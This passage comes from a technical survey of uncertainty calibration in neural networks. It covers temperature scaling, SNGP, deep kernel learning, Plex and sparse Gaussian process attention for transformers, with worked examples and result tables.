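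Another complication is that the temperature for vote shares was fitted using examples from the test set, while the other temperature was fitted on a separate validation set. On the MNLI pairs, switching to the temperature fitted on vote shares cut DistilBERT's ECE from 0.241 to 0.041. If that ECE is measured against majority labels, as it is for the images in the study, disagreement between annotators cannot explain the whole improvement, and part of it must come from the difference between the validation and test data. On the SNLI pairs, the same switch raised DistilBERT's ECE from 0.091 to 0.130, as expected if disagreement were the main factor there.

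*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem on the same two datasets by fitting one temperature to majority labels and another to the full vote shares, using the same calibration examples. It measures the ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, switching from majority labels to vote shares raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 and cut the ECE from 4.29% to 1.51%. For the language model RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, the ECE fell from 10.55% to 3.22%. So disagreement between annotators affects calibration on its own, for images as well as text, even if Dogah's Brier scores barely showed it for images.

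Tao and colleagues predicted a temperature for each input from four features of its logits. When they fitted the predictor on majority labels, the ECE was slightly higher than with a single temperature, at 4.40% on CIFAR-10H and 11.36% on ChaosNLI. Replacing the majority label with one randomly chosen annotator's vote per calibration example worked as well as using all 51 or 100 votes, because the random votes average out over thousands of examples. An organisation that has kept its annotators' individual answers can therefore calibrate on those without collecting anything new.

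Whether vote shares are the right target depends on the task. A blurry CIFAR-10 photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and divided votes reflect how hard it is to see which. Measuring how often the model names the actual animal still requires the true labels. The case for vote shares is stronger with sentence pairs, which may have no correct label apart from readers' interpretations.

### Predicting the temperature from features

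If one temperature cannot serve clean and blurred images at once, the obvious remedy is to use two and choose between them. The method of Yu and colleagues, multi-domain temperature scaling, works along these lines without being told which kind of image it has received. It has three steps:

1. For each known domain, such as each hospital, fit an ordinary temperature on labelled examples from that domain.
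2. Take the features that the network computes just before its logits, and fit a linear regression that predicts an example's domain temperature from its features.
3. For a new input, compute its features, predict a temperature from them and divide the logits by it.

The features usually contain more information than the logits. A network with ten classes may compress 2,048 features into ten logits, so two images can have different features but the same logits. The regression could therefore give the clean photograph in the example a lower temperature than the blurred one. If the two photographs also have the same features, the regression gives them the same temperature and fails as any other method would.

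The table gives the average ECE, in percent, on domains that the team held back from calibration. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 consists of photographs of landmarks from different contributors.

| Data | Network | No correction | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
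| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| RxRx1 | DenseNet-121 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
| GLDv2 | ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
| GLDv2 | ViT-Small | 11.00 | 9.65 | 9.01 |

The gain is large on the cell images, where four known experiments were enough to improve calibration on fourteen new ones. It is small for the two transformers (the ViT rows), and on ImageNet-C the transformer had little error to remove. The ImageNet-C test is also easy, because the known domains were the clean images and severities 1 and 5, so the new domains, severities 2 to 4, lay between corruptions the calibrator already covered. On all three datasets, the predicted temperature beat the single one on more than half of the new domains and was slightly worse on the rest. It helped most where the single temperature had done badly.

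If a model is well calibrated on each domain, its average confidence on a domain estimates its accuracy there without labels. On the new cell experiments, the ResNet-50's average confidence differed from its true accuracy by 13.7 points with one temperature and by 4.8 points with predicted temperatures. A laboratory could use this estimate to notice that a model's accuracy has dropped on its latest batch of images.

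The method needs labelled examples from several domains and a record of each example's domain. New domains must also resemble the old ones. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error in a new domain that depends mainly on the error in the known domains and the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of known ones. A method fitted on 20 hospitals will probably work at a 21st whose patients and scanners resemble some blend of theirs, but there is no such assurance if the new hospital has an entirely new type of scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues call these requirements highly impractical and left the method out of their comparison. A Gaussian process layer is supposed to work with only the original training data, by using each input's distance from that data.

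## A Gaussian process on the last layer

In an ordinary classifier, the last layer multiplies an input's features by a set of weights to get the logits. Its confidence therefore depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between the classes, even when no training example is nearby. Features far from the boundary can get a higher confidence than any training example did. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to prevent this. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits the weights of the earlier layers so that dissimilar inputs get dissimilar features.

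The design follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose a model has no information about the right answers outside its training domain, and the answers there are the ones that make its predictions score worst. The best prediction is then a weighted average of the model's own probabilities and equal probabilities for every class, where the weight on the model's own is the chance that the input is familiar. If a model with ten classes gives its first choice a probability of 0.95, and the input has a 70% chance of being familiar, the best confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.70. Calculating this requires some measure of familiarity, and distance from the training data is the natural one.

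The worst case is too pessimistic for corrupted images, since a model that usually classifies blurred trucks correctly would be badly underconfident at 0.1. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper on SNGP, acknowledges that equal probabilities are a conservative choice when the new inputs resemble a known class, such as pickup trucks shown to a model trained on trucks. So the theory supports lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't determine how much lower it should be for a mild shift.

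### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process on the last layer measures distances between features, and the network may discard any information that doesn't help it classify the training data. For example, a network trained to separate red balls from blue balls needs only colour, so it may give a red cube the same features as a red ball. The kernel value between the two is then at its maximum, and the cube gets the same low variance and the same confidence as the ball. Researchers call this feature collapse, and no choice of kernel on the last layer can fix it.

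Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on points in a plane that form two interlocking moons, one for each class. When they put a Gaussian process on an unconstrained 12-layer network, the model's uncertainty still mostly followed the distance from the boundary between the moons. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were also confident far from the data. When they limited the network's weights, the model's uncertainty was much like that of an exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates.

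The limits work because ResNets and transformers consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(h) to its input h. Suppose that for any two inputs, the corrections differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. One block can then shrink a distance to no less than 1 − α of its size and stretch it to no more than 1 + α. After L blocks,

(1 − α)^L × original distance ≤ new distance ≤ (1 + α)^L × original distance

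To keep α small, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step it estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c divided by the estimate.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, a distance can change by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5 the range is 0.001 to 58, which hardly rules out collapse. Liu and colleagues found that convolutional networks performed well only with a looser limit than the theory requires, and they wondered whether some other mechanism was involved. A very strict limit, however, pushes each block towards copying its input. Distances cannot be preserved exactly when the features have fewer dimensions than the image.

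### Random features and the Laplace approximation

SNGP is not a sparse variational Gaussian process. It avoids the N × N kernel table with random Fourier features instead of inducing points, in four steps:

1. Project the network's features h onto D random directions, add a random offset to each and take the cosine: φ(h) = √(2s/D) cos(Wh + b). The directions W and offsets b stay fixed during training. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024, and s is the variance of the function before any data.
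2. Compute each class's logit as the dot product of φ(h) with a vector of weights β. Ordinary gradient descent trains β together with the rest of the network, on the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large β.
3. During the last pass through the training data, add up Σ⁻¹ = I + sum over examples of p(1 − p) φφᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of the class. Inverting this 1,024 × 1,024 matrix gives Σ, the covariance of β under the Laplace approximation.
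4. For a new input, compute the variance v = φᵀΣφ, divide the logits by √(1 + πv/8) and apply the softmax.

The cosines work because the dot product of φ(h) and φ(h′) approximates the RBF kernel s exp(−|h − h′|²/2). Each random direction defines a cosine wave across feature space. Two nearby inputs have almost the same value on every wave, so the products of their values add up, while for distant inputs positive and negative products cancel. With 1,024 waves and s = 1, the typical error in a kernel value is about 0.02 to 0.03. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

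In the third step, the factor p(1 − p) comes from the curvature of the loss. An example with a predicted probability of 0.5 contributes 25 times as much as one with 0.99, so examples that the network classifies with near certainty do little to reduce the variance.

The division in the fourth step approximates the average of the softmax over the logits' Gaussian distribution. The 2020 experiments instead used ten samples from that distribution, which requires no extra passes through the network. The two approaches performed similarly in the 2022 paper.

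### A near input and a far one

Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, and a single logit for A. It has 100 training examples with identical features, 90 of them in class A, and s is 10. At those features the logit is about 2.2, a probability of 0.9, and the variance is 10/(1 + 100 × 0.09 × 10), or 0.11. Dividing the logit by √(1 + 0.39 × 0.11), or 1.02, barely changes it.

At distance 1 in feature space, the kernel has fallen to 0.61 of its maximum. The logit shrinks by the same proportion, to 1.33, and the variance rises to 6.4. The divisor is now 1.87, which brings the logit down to 0.71.

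| Distance from the training examples | Logit | Variance | Adjusted logit | Confidence before adjustment | Confidence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 6.4 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The variance hardly matters at distance 3, because the logit is already close to zero. It matters most at intermediate distances, where the logit still favours one class but little data supports that prediction.

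The size of the adjustment depends on s. If s were 1 and the logit at distance 1 were still 1.33, the confidence would drop only from 0.79 to 0.77. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues choose s by minimising the NLL on a small held-out set of familiar examples, and they note that it acts much like the temperature in temperature scaling. Unlike a single temperature, SNGP's divisor also varies from input to input. But comparing this SNGP with an uncorrected network partly means comparing a calibrated model with an uncalibrated one.

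### Which part improves calibration

Both papers tested each half of SNGP separately on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many filters per layer. The table gives the ECE on corrupted CIFAR images, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 2020 | CIFAR-10-C, 2022 | CIFAR-100-C, 2020 | CIFAR-100-C, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
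| Limited weights only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.059 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.146 |

SNGP does well in both papers, but for different reasons. In the 2020 paper, using the Gaussian process alone or limiting the weights alone made calibration on CIFAR-10-C worse, and only the combination helped, as expected from the argument about feature collapse. In the 2022 paper, the Gaussian process alone gave almost all of the improvement on both datasets.

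The most likely explanation is the number s, which the 2020 equations don't contain. If so, much of the gain in 2022 could come from fitting one number on held-out data. A comparison with a temperature-scaled standard network would settle the question, but neither paper's CIFAR results include one. On clean CIFAR-100 images, SNGP cut the ECE from 0.107 to 0.030 in 2022, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that a fitted temperature could do as well. Temperature scaling is less reliable on corrupted images, so the Gaussian process may contribute more there.

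The method also scaled to ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, the ECE fell from 0.103 to 0.049 with the Gaussian process alone and to 0.045 with SNGP, compared with 0.047 for a deep ensemble. The ensemble still had the better NLL (2.82 against 3.03) because it classified 44.9% of the images correctly, compared with 41.1% for SNGP. SNGP leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, so it can't close that gap.

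Data augmentation sometimes reduced calibration error more than SNGP did. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix, which trains on randomly altered versions of each image, reduced the standard network's ECE from 0.153 to 0.035 and raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%. Adding SNGP reduced the ECE further, to 0.026. On CIFAR-100-C, however, SNGP alone had a lower ECE (0.060) than AugMix alone (0.131).

Liu and colleagues recommend combining SNGP with ensembles where resources permit and say that this improves every metric, but in their own results calibration sometimes got worse. An ensemble of ten SNGPs had an ECE of 0.042 on CIFAR-10-C, less than half that of a single SNGP. On clean ImageNet images, however, the ensemble's ECE was 0.039, against 0.013 for a single SNGP, and adding dropout to SNGP on clean CIFAR-100 images raised the ECE from 0.030 to 0.128. Averaging and the Gaussian process both lower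 confidence, so together they can probably lower it too far.

### Intent classification with BERT

The main test on a transformer used BERT, a 2018 language model, in a version with about 110 million parameters. The task was to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 services, such as booking a flight, with 150 training sentences for each. The test data also contained out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the services. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the ordinary requests and calibration on both kinds together, so these ECEs are not comparable with those from normal test sets. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates the two kinds of request.

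| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10 ms |
| Limited weights only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 86 ms |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84 ms |

SNGP matched the ensemble's calibration and slightly exceeded its AUROC while taking a fifth of the time. The Gaussian process alone improved detection but tripled the ECE. This looks like good evidence that a transformer needs the limits on its weights.

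But the 2022 paper repeats the BERT figures, so they probably come from the original version of the method, without a fitted s. On images, the Gaussian process on its own went from harmful to sufficient between the two papers, but the BERT table can't show whether the same would happen with text. Later work on Gaussian process attention also uses SNGP as a baseline on small transformers.

### Inducing points and overfitting

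In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUE, a method closer to the sparse Gaussian processes described in the background section. DUE places inducing points in the feature space and constrains the network to preserve distances between inputs. It needs no pretraining and, by their account, takes no longer to train than a standard softmax classifier. It beat the other methods that use a single pass through the network at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

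The two approximations can behave differently away from the data. In a one-dimensional example in their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues compared both with an exact Gaussian process. With random features, the mean returned to zero outside the data, as it did in the exact process, apart from some ripples caused by the cosines. With inducing points, the mean stayed below zero there and depended on where the points lay. Liu and colleagues present the comparison only as an illustration and note that newer variational methods may avoid this problem.

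Training the network and the kernel together raises a separate worry about overfitting. The classic objective for a Gaussian process is the log-probability of the training outputs, log p(y), also known as the log marginal likelihood. Up to a constant, its negative is

½ log|K + σ²I| + ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The first term penalises complexity. It depends on the determinant of the kernel matrix and falls when the training inputs become more similar. The second term measures how badly the kernel fits the outputs.

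In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) argue that a kernel containing a neural network can overfit under this objective. Once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel, the fit term equals N/2 whatever the other settings are. Training can then improve the objective mainly through the determinant, by making the inputs' features as correlated as possible. A small kernel with one length scale can do this only to a limited extent, but a network with millions of weights can do it much more, and may then predict poorly on new data.

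Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the derivation. The best scale itself depends on the outputs and on the kernel's other settings, so putting it back into the objective leaves

(N/2) log[(1/N) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y] + ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|

where K̂ and σ̂² are the kernel table and the noise after dividing out the scale. The first term still rewards a good fit. If the determinant dominated, they add, an ordinary RBF kernel would always learn a huge length scale and its fits would look almost like straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

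Each side is partly right, as an example with two training inputs shows. Let σ̂² be 0.1 and let ρ be the kernel value between the inputs. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the determinant term falls from 0.10 to −0.46, whatever the outputs are. The full objective depends on the outputs. It rises from 0 to 1.15 if they are opposite (1 and −1), so training keeps the inputs apart, and it falls from 0 to −1.15 if they are equal (1 and 1), so training pushes the inputs together.

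The fit term therefore prevents the network from merging inputs indiscriminately, even though doing so would improve the determinant term. But a flexible network can do well on both terms by merging inputs that share an output, which is a form of feature collapse. This is also overfitting if some of those inputs share an output only by chance. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit and suggest remedies including pretraining the network, weight decay and a conditional version of the objective, which measures the likelihood of some of the data given the rest. So their correction weakens one explanation of overfitting but does not show that deep kernels avoid it.

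SNGP trains on the ordinary classification loss, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. It can still overfit in the usual way, which is why Liu and colleagues fit s on held-out data. The argument is more relevant to DUE, because its variational training maximises a lower bound on the same log-probability.

### Large pretrained transformers

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested last-layer Gaussian processes on much larger transformers, with up to about a billion parameters: the Vision Transformer for images and Google's language model T5. It combined a new last layer with BatchEnsemble, a lightweight substitute for a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members share one weight matrix, which each member multiplies entry by entry by a matrix built from two vectors of its own, so an extra member needs very little memory.

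Plex's best text model has a Gaussian process as its last layer, but its best image model has a heteroscedastic layer, which models noise in the labels and ignores distance from the training data. Plex's strong results on images are therefore not evidence for Gaussian processes.

When Tran and colleagues tested the Gaussian process on its own, the benefit was small and mostly limited to text. In one test, a model had to detect requests outside its known intents. The table gives the AUROC for requests from new subject areas and for new requests within familiar areas.

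| Text model | New subject areas | Familiar subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| BatchEnsemble and Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble and Gaussian process | 0.999 | 0.916 |

The Gaussian process improved the standard model and the deep ensemble but made BatchEnsemble slightly worse. It helped more on sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. When the models could pass their least certain cases on these pairs to a judge that is always right, adding a Gaussian process raised the combined system's AUROC from 0.811 to 0.842 for the standard model and from 0.826 to 0.885 for the deep ensemble.

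On images, adding the layer changed the AUROC for detecting foreign classes by at most 0.004 in each of five tests. On retinal photographs, Tran and colleagues measured average accuracy as they set aside more and more of each model's least certain cases. The Gaussian process did slightly worse than the standard model on all four test sets, two of which involved a shift.

Pretraining seems to make part of SNGP unnecessary. Tran and colleagues dropped the limits on the weights because the pretrained features already reflected differences in meaning, and they found the last layer sufficient without them. Adding the Gaussian process only during fine-tuning worked about as well as also using it in pretraining. One can therefore add it to an existing transformer, although the model still needs fine-tuning.

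The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same features more simply, often detected out-of-distribution images better. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, taking their spread into account. For a standard transformer, it separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.929 for the model's confidence and 0.927 for the confidence of the model with a Gaussian process. So the pretrained features contained the relevant distances, but the Gaussian process layer made little use of them. However, the Mahalanobis distance only ranks inputs and doesn't give a calibrated probability.

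Both pretraining and the added components affected calibration. Image models pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of up to four billion web images, consistently had a lower ECE than those pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K. With the same pretraining data, Plex had an ECE about 3 percentage points lower than the standard model on shifted images, and the gain on text was similar. On text, the medium-sized Plex was better calibrated on average than the large standard model. Plex's gains over the standard model come from BatchEnsemble and the new last layer together, and for images that layer was the heteroscedastic one.

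### Does the uncertainty track mistakes?

Most of these tests check whether a model is less certain about inputs unlike its training data. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's uncertainty rises with its error rate as the data gradually change. They compared SNGP and several related single-pass methods with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The tasks were classifying corrupted images and semantic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel of an image, here a street scene. For segmentation, they used corrupted photographs and a driving simulator that can vary the conditions realistically.

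They conclude that the single-pass methods detect foreign inputs well but that many are poorly calibrated under both artificial and realistic shifts. The strength of some feature constraints was also only weakly related to performance. This is a problem for the theory behind SNGP, under which better preservation of distances should give better uncertainty estimates. They left out DUE because they expected it to add little to the SNGP results.

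They wrongly criticize Liu and colleagues for testing calibration only on familiar data. The 2020 paper reports the ECE on corrupted CIFAR images, where SNGP did much better than a standard network, and the 2022 paper adds similar results for corrupted ImageNet images.

Those results don't refute the main finding, because Postels and colleagues use "calibration" for the correlation between uncertainty and performance, while the ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Raising s lowers nearly all of a model's confidences, which can remove a large gap while leaving the order of the predictions almost unchanged. The confidences are then no better at distinguishing mistakes from correct predictions. Liu and colleagues likewise found that changing s had little effect on detection.

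The retinal experiments of Tran and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the photographs came from a different country and different equipment, accuracy stopped improving after a certain share of the least certain cases had been set aside. This happened to every model, with or without a Gaussian process layer.

### A Gaussian process over attention scores

More recent work in pathology moves the Gaussian process from the logits to the step before them. A scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into patches and a network turns each patch into a feature vector. Usually only the whole slide has a label, such as "tumour". A common design gives each patch an attention score, averages the feature vectors using the resulting weights, and classifies the average. This attention has a single stage, unlike a transformer's many layers of queries and keys.

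*SGPMIL* (2025) places a sparse Gaussian process on the attention scores, which gives a distribution over each patch's score. The inputs are the patches' feature vectors, and the inducing points are a small set of learned prototype patches that represent all the patches on all the training slides. The model draws several sets of scores, uses each set to compute a weighted average of the features, and passes each average through a linear layer and a softmax. *Probabilistic Attention based on Gaussian Processes for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) uses a sparse Gaussian process in a similar way. *SGPMIL* adds feature scaling to the formula for the mean, which speeds up training.

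Suppose a suspicious patch has a logit of 4 for "tumour" and the rest of the slide has −1. If the patch gets a weight of 0.9 in one draw and 0.3 in another, the slide's logits are 3.5 and 0.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.97 and 0.62, which average 0.80. A model that used only the average weight of 0.6 would give 0.88, so accounting for uncertainty about which patches matter lowers the confidence in the diagnosis.

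*SGPMIL* reports gains mainly at the patch level, with more reliable and better calibrated maps of which parts of a slide are relevant. It describes its performance on whole slides as competitive, so the evidence for better-calibrated diagnoses is weaker. The design can also miss some shifts. If a new stain changes every patch on a slide in the same way and leaves their features nearly identical to one another, every set of attention weights gives nearly the same average. The confidence of the prediction for the slide then hardly changes, however uncertain the attention scores are.

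## Sparse Gaussian process attention

Chen and Li's sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA) puts a Gaussian process on the output of attention in every layer of a transformer. The pathology models put one on the attention scores, in a network with a single stage of attention. With SGPA, uncertainty can arise at any depth in the network, whereas SNGP adds it only at the last layer.

### Attention as the mean of a Gaussian process

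The exponentiated dot product of a query and a key measures how similar they are, as a kernel does. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes attention as a kernel smoother, in which each value's weight is its kernel score divided by the sum of all the scores. Chen and Li replace the exponentiated dot product of separate queries and keys with a symmetric kernel, and they drop the division by the sum.

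Take a sequence of T tokens and one dimension of the output. Let v be the list of the tokens' values in that dimension, and K_qk the T × T table of kernel values between queries and keys. Attention with this kernel, or kernel attention, computes

output = K_qk v

The mean of a sparse Gaussian process is cᵀC⁻¹m, where m holds the fitted means at the inducing points. If the keys are the inducing points and the queries are the new inputs, this becomes

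mean = K_qk K_kk⁻¹ m

This equals the attention output if v = K_kk⁻¹ m.

Suppose a sequence has two tokens with values v = (2, 1), and the kernel is 1 between each token and itself and 0.5 between the two tokens. Kernel attention outputs 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for the first token and 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 for the second. A sparse Gaussian process with fitted means m = (2.5, 2) at the two keys gives the same outputs. The network doesn't have to invert K_kk to compute them, because it produces v directly and leaves m implicit.

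The identity holds for any values at all, since every v corresponds to some m, namely K_kk v. So it gives no reason by itself to expect better predictions. Its benefit is that the Gaussian process also has a covariance, which ordinary attention lacks:

covariance = K_qq + K_qk K_kk⁻¹ (S − K_kk) K_kk⁻¹ K_kq

Here S is the fitted covariance of the function values at the keys. The diagonal entries of the result are the variances of the tokens' outputs. Each output dimension of each attention head is a separate Gaussian process, and the dimensions of a head share a kernel.

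### Why queries and keys share a projection

A standard transformer uses one matrix to turn a token into a query and another to turn it into a key. The first token may then score 0.8 against the second while the second scores 0.2 against the first, so a verb can attend strongly to its subject without the subject attending to the verb. But if the output is a random function of the token, the covariance between two tokens' outputs is the same in either order. Chen and Li therefore use the same matrix for queries and keys.

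A symmetric table of covariances can still be invalid. If two outputs each had a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1.5, their difference would have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −1, but a variance can't be negative. A valid kernel rules out such tables for every set of inputs. Chen and Li use the RBF kernel for images and, for text, the exponential kernel exp(q·k/√d) with shared projections.

Dividing by the sum of the scores would also break the symmetry. Suppose tokens A and B have a kernel value of 0.8 between them, and a third token, C, has 0.1 with A and 0.3 with B. The scores in A's row sum to 1.9 and those in B's to 2.1, so after division the weight from A to B is 0.42 and the weight from B to A is 0.38. But without the division, the size of an output depends on how many similar tokens there are. If 60 patches of sky are nearly identical, the output for each is about 60 times as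 large as it would be with softmax attention, and the rest of the network has to handle the difference in scale.

Sharing the projection seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Tsai and colleagues trained some transformers with separate projections and others with a shared one, to translate German into English and to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per word, and lower is better.

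| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| RBF | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

These models kept the division by the sum, so the results don't show the effect of dropping it. The models were also small by later standards. In *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024) object that attention is inherently asymmetric, and their method removes the shared projection.

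### The standard form

Chen and Li call the version with one inducing point per token standard SGPA. Its main problem is that the keys, which act as the inducing points, depend on the input. An ordinary sparse Gaussian process has one set of inducing points for the whole dataset, so it can use a single matrix inverse for every prediction. In a transformer, each sequence has its own keys in every layer and head, and each set of keys requires inverting a different K_kk.

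Inverting a T × T matrix takes steps proportional to T³, while ordinary attention takes about T². Going from 64 tokens to 512 multiplies the number of steps by 64 for ordinary attention and by 512 for the inversion. The matrix S must also change with the keys, so the network has to compute T × T numbers for each sequence and head.

The shared projection also means that distance from the training data has no direct effect on the uncertainty. In self-attention, each token's query is now the same vector as its key, so K_qq, K_qk and K_kk are the same matrix. The covariance formula then reduces to S, which the network outputs. Training still requires the inverse of K_kk, because the KL penalty in the evidence lower bound compares S with K_kk.

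The standard form also underfits. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.4%, compared with 77.9% for the version that Chen and Li recommend. The KL penalty is a likely cause. In an ordinary sparse Gaussian process, the penalty applies once to the whole dataset, so its share per example shrinks as the dataset grows. In standard SGPA, each sequence has its own inducing values and its own penalty.

A rough calculation shows how large the penalty can be. Reducing the variance of one inducing value from 1 to 0.01 adds ½(0.01 − 1 + log 100), or about 1.8, to the penalty. With ten classes, going from equal probabilities to complete certainty about the right answer raises the log-probability of one image's label by log 10, or about 2.3. An image has dozens of tokens, and each token has many output dimensions, so the penalty for making them all precise is far larger than this gain. If the penalty has full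 weight, the best trade-off leaves most outputs noisy.

### Global inducing points

The recommended version, decoupled SGPA, uses two sets of inducing points. The local ones are the sequence's own keys, as before. The global ones are M learned points that all sequences share, similar to the globally relevant inducing variables in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence, 2013). Both sets contribute to the mean, but only the global points affect the covariance.

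With the subscript a for the local keys and g for the global ones, the formulas are

mean = (K_qa − K_qg K_gg⁻¹ K_ga) v_a + K_qg v_g

covariance = K_qq + K_qg K_gg⁻¹ (S_g − K_gg) K_gg⁻¹ K_gq

The last term of the mean is kernel attention to the global keys, with learned values v_g. The first term is kernel attention to the sequence's own tokens, after subtracting the part of the similarity that the global points already account for. The covariance is that of a sparse Gaussian process with the global points as inducing points.

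The construction comes from *Orthogonally Decoupled Variational Gaussian Processes* (2018). *Spherical Inducing Features for Orthogonally-Decoupled Gaussian Processes* (2023) explains a general version of it by splitting the function into two independent parts, f = g + h. The global points determine g, and h is the remainder. The approximation changes the mean of h from its prior value but keeps its prior covariance. The local keys therefore do not appear in the covariance formula, so a model can use many points for the mean and few for the covariance.

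It also makes the local part of the KL penalty cheap. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance depends only on the difference between their means, and here it comes to

½ v_aᵀ (K_aa − K_ag K_gg⁻¹ K_ga) v_a

The method inverts the M × M matrix K_gg instead of a T × T matrix. Each head needs only one inverse, which all sequences in a training batch share to reduce their variance. This inverse is fixed after training. The remaining computation grows with T² because each token still attends to every other, and Mahfoozi and colleagues consider even this impractical for long sequences.

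### Familiar and unfamiliar tokens

The global points make SGPA sensitive to distance, unlike the standard form. Suppose SGPA has one global point, with a value of 1 and a fitted variance of 0.1, and an RBF kernel with a variance and length scale of 1. The sequence is a single token with a local value of 2. If c is the kernel value between the token and the global point, the mean is 2(1 − c²) + c and the variance is 1 − 0.9c².

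| Distance from the global point | Global part of the mean | Local part of the mean | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.00 |

Far from the global point, the variance returns to its prior value, as in an exact Gaussian process, but the mean approaches the token's own local value rather than zero, because every token is perfectly similar to its own key. Chen and Li acknowledge that the mean may be unreliable far from the training data.

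This could be a serious weakness for calibration. The kernel caps the variance at 1 in this example, but the local value, a learned projection of the token, has no cap. If an unfamiliar token had a local value of 10, its output would be about 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise would hardly affect the layers that follow. During training, the KL penalty discourages large local values on tokens far from the global points, but it can't be applied to inputs that appear only after training.

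With the exponential kernel, the variance before any data is exp(|q|²/√d), which depends on the length of the token's query vector q. On text, the variance therefore reflects vector length as well as distance, so an unfamiliar token with a short vector can have a lower variance than a familiar one with a long vector.

Chen and Li also acknowledge that the model gives only marginal uncertainty, meaning a separate distribution for each sequence. Two photographs have different local keys, and the method provides no joint distribution over both, so it can't show, for example, whether the model is likely to be wrong about both at once. This doesn't matter for ECE or NLL, which score predictions one at a time. It would matter to someone choosing which hundred images to label next, because the labels are less useful if the images are all uncertain for the same reason.

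### From one layer to the next

A layer's output is now a distribution, but the next layer expects vectors. SGPA bridges the gap by sampling. In each layer it works as follows:

1. Process each token's vector from the previous layer with a small network. One projection of the result gives the token's query, which is also its local key, and another gives its local value.
2. Apply the same small network and the first projection to the layer's global inducing points to get the global keys.
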